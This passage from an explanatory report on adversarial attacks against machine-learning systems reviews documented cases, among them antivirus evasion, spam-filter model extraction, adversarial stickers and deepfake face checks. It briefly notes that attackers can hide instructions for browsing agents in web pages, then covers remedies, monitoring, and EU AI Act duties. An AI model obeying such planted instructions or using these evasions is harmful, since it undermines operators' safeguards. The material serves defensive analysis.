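Raff and colleagues apply these ideas to eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Two involve copying a competitor's translations or search results, which robust accuracy doesn't measure. These are the other six:

| Case | What happened | Remedy according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text from the product's list of harmless files made malware look harmless | A more robust model |
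| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed its code and training data | Better basic security, with a robust model as a second line of defence |
| Government tax office in China | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photographs and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the model from data in email headers and used it to get past the original | None, because other parts of the filter still worked |
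| Sticker on a hat | A printed pattern disrupted face recognition | Cropping the image, or a person who notices the sticker |
| Speaker verification | A sound played during speech made the system accept the wrong person | Accepting only registered devices |

The cases show that an alternative often exists, but they don't establish how often. Raff and colleagues chose public examples and excluded those that relied only on human effort. They also proposed most of the remedies afterwards and didn't test them. Their claim about "most" companies therefore rests mainly on the cost model and their own estimates of how likely each kind of attack is.

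### Systems that act directly on a model's output

Most of these remedies put a barrier in front of the model or a second check behind it. They are harder to apply when a system acts on the model's output immediately. The tax office's system did this, since a successful face check was enough to validate an invoice. A second form of identification could still have stopped the fraud, so a more robust model wasn't the only solution, or the best one.

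Limits on accounts or queries don't help protect antivirus software, because attackers can install it on their own computers and test as many files as they like without the supplier noticing. The software also has to judge a file before the user opens it, which leaves no time for human review. In this case, Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable options.

Agents fall in between. Attackers can hide an instruction on a web page without having an account with the operator, so a sign-up barrier doesn't stop them. But the operator can limit which tools the agent may use or require confirmation before a payment. Safeguards around the model can also help a lot, as they did in Anthropic's browsing tests. They can't fully replace a robust model, because an agent that asks for confirmation before every step is hardly useful, and some safeguards are learned detectors that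 attackers can also target.

Raff and colleagues recommend robust models for high-risk systems at governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as ordinary security improves. An operator who accepts the risk today should therefore repeat the calculation when attacks become more frequent or the model gets more authority. For the invented classifier, staff checks are the better immediate response, and its developers can include the new attacks when they train the next regular version. If an ordinary error costs €1 and the gain under attack is again five points, they can give up at most half a point of clean accuracy.

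### Testing again and closing the alert

After developers change the model, the testers run both suites again on the original photographs and on new ones. They should also design an attack against the change itself, because training the model on a newly published attack may make it resistant to that attack and little else.

Staff checks don't change the model's robust accuracy, which stays at 590 of 1,000 attacked photographs, so the operator has to test the checks separately. The testers can mix 50 altered photographs that fool the model into the reviewers' work. If staff correct 47 of them, then where staff review every decision, they would correct about 385 of the model's 410 errors, and about 975 of the 1,000 photographs would end up with the right label. The owner can then close the alert as "risk accepted with staff checks" and set a date for the next decision.

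The final record should contain the cause, the response, the new result and any fault in the procedure. Here the testers should automatically check the suite's hash before each run, so the same mistake can't happen again.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

For some systems, the law also requires monitoring and reports. Under the EU AI Act, most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment or as a safety component of critical infrastructure. A classifier that only sorts photographs of parcels would probably not be high-risk. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work.

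- **Article 15** requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It doesn't set a minimum score. It treats adversarial examples under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for resistance to errors and faults, so a compliance team that looks only under "robustness" may miss the relevant paragraph.
- **Article 26** requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to believe that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they have to inform the provider and the authority and suspend its use.
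- **Article 72** requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan.
- **Article 73** requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A crossed threshold is not by itself a serious incident, because a failed test on a copy of the model has none of these effects. The crossing may still create a duty under Article 26 if it reveals a risk. If the exposure check finds that an attack caused serious harm, the deadlines in Article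 73 apply.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Articles 72 and 73 also concern high-risk systems, but they are in a different chapter from Articles 15 and 26, so providers should check their dates separately.

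### Missing standards and Spain's interim advice

Companies can show compliance most easily by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that gives them a presumption of conformity with the law. The European Commission has requested such standards on subjects including robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two European standards bodies announced special measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

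The draft that many documents cite for robustness, prEN 18229-2, now covers transparency. Luxembourg's official overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists it as "Transparency". *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, still gives the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the description below it is of a transparency standard. DIN lists robustness as a new project, Part 5, which began on 4 August 2026 and has no draft in its entry, so a finished robustness standard seems very unlikely by the end of the year. The cybersecurity standard, which matters more for adversarial examples because of how Article 15 treats them, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as a full draft, prEN 18282, on which national members could comment from May.

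In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency offers a non-binding guide to robustness. AESIA (2025) advises providers to do the following:

- Document the minimum acceptable value of each robustness metric.
- Alert a human operator when the system no longer meets a minimum, and shut the system down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time.
- Prepare backups and a restricted "safety mode".
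- Keep the test and production environments identical.
- Record each problem with its cause, whether the fix is temporary or permanent, and how well it worked.
- Update the documentation and notify deployers if the system can no longer meet a documented minimum.

The advice on automatic shutdown is reasonable for a system with a tested fallback, but stopping a service that people depend on could do more harm than a slightly lower robustness score. The invented operator could instead send all decisions worth more than €500 to staff if neither the service owner nor the deputy replies by 17:00. The guide still describes prEN 18229-2 as the future robustness standard. For classifiers with several classes, it suggests metrics such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Such metrics reveal adversarial weaknesses only if testers calculate them on attacked inputs.

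### Evidence that monitoring works

There is little evidence on how well monitoring works in live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and most of the rest from the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, only nine evaluate monitoring in live production, while 24 report offline or controlled tests and 45 give no formal evaluation. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, reports that incident resolution became 20% to 30% faster, but Naveed and colleagues count this among the claims without a formal evaluation.

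The existing evaluations mostly measure whether a monitor detects problems and how quickly it runs. They seldom measure whether people then made better decisions or whether a business lost less money. Most of the review also concerns problems other than robustness, such as drift, poor data and slow responses, so it leaves open whether robustness alerts are useful. An operator who wants to find out will have to keep records of what each alert led to.

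Naveed and colleagues are inconsistent about how much people are involved in responding to alerts. They write in the abstract that response still involves people substantially, but in the detailed results they describe response as mostly automated and analysis as largely human. The difference probably comes from what they counted as a response, since they list only two techniques, automatic blocking of unacceptable content and automated retraining. The list omits rollbacks, staff checks and accepting a risk, which people usually decide on.

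Neither automated response would have solved the November problem. A filter that blocks unacceptable content wouldn't catch a photograph that looks normal, and retraining on recent traffic wouldn't make the classifier resistant to an attack that may not appear in that traffic.
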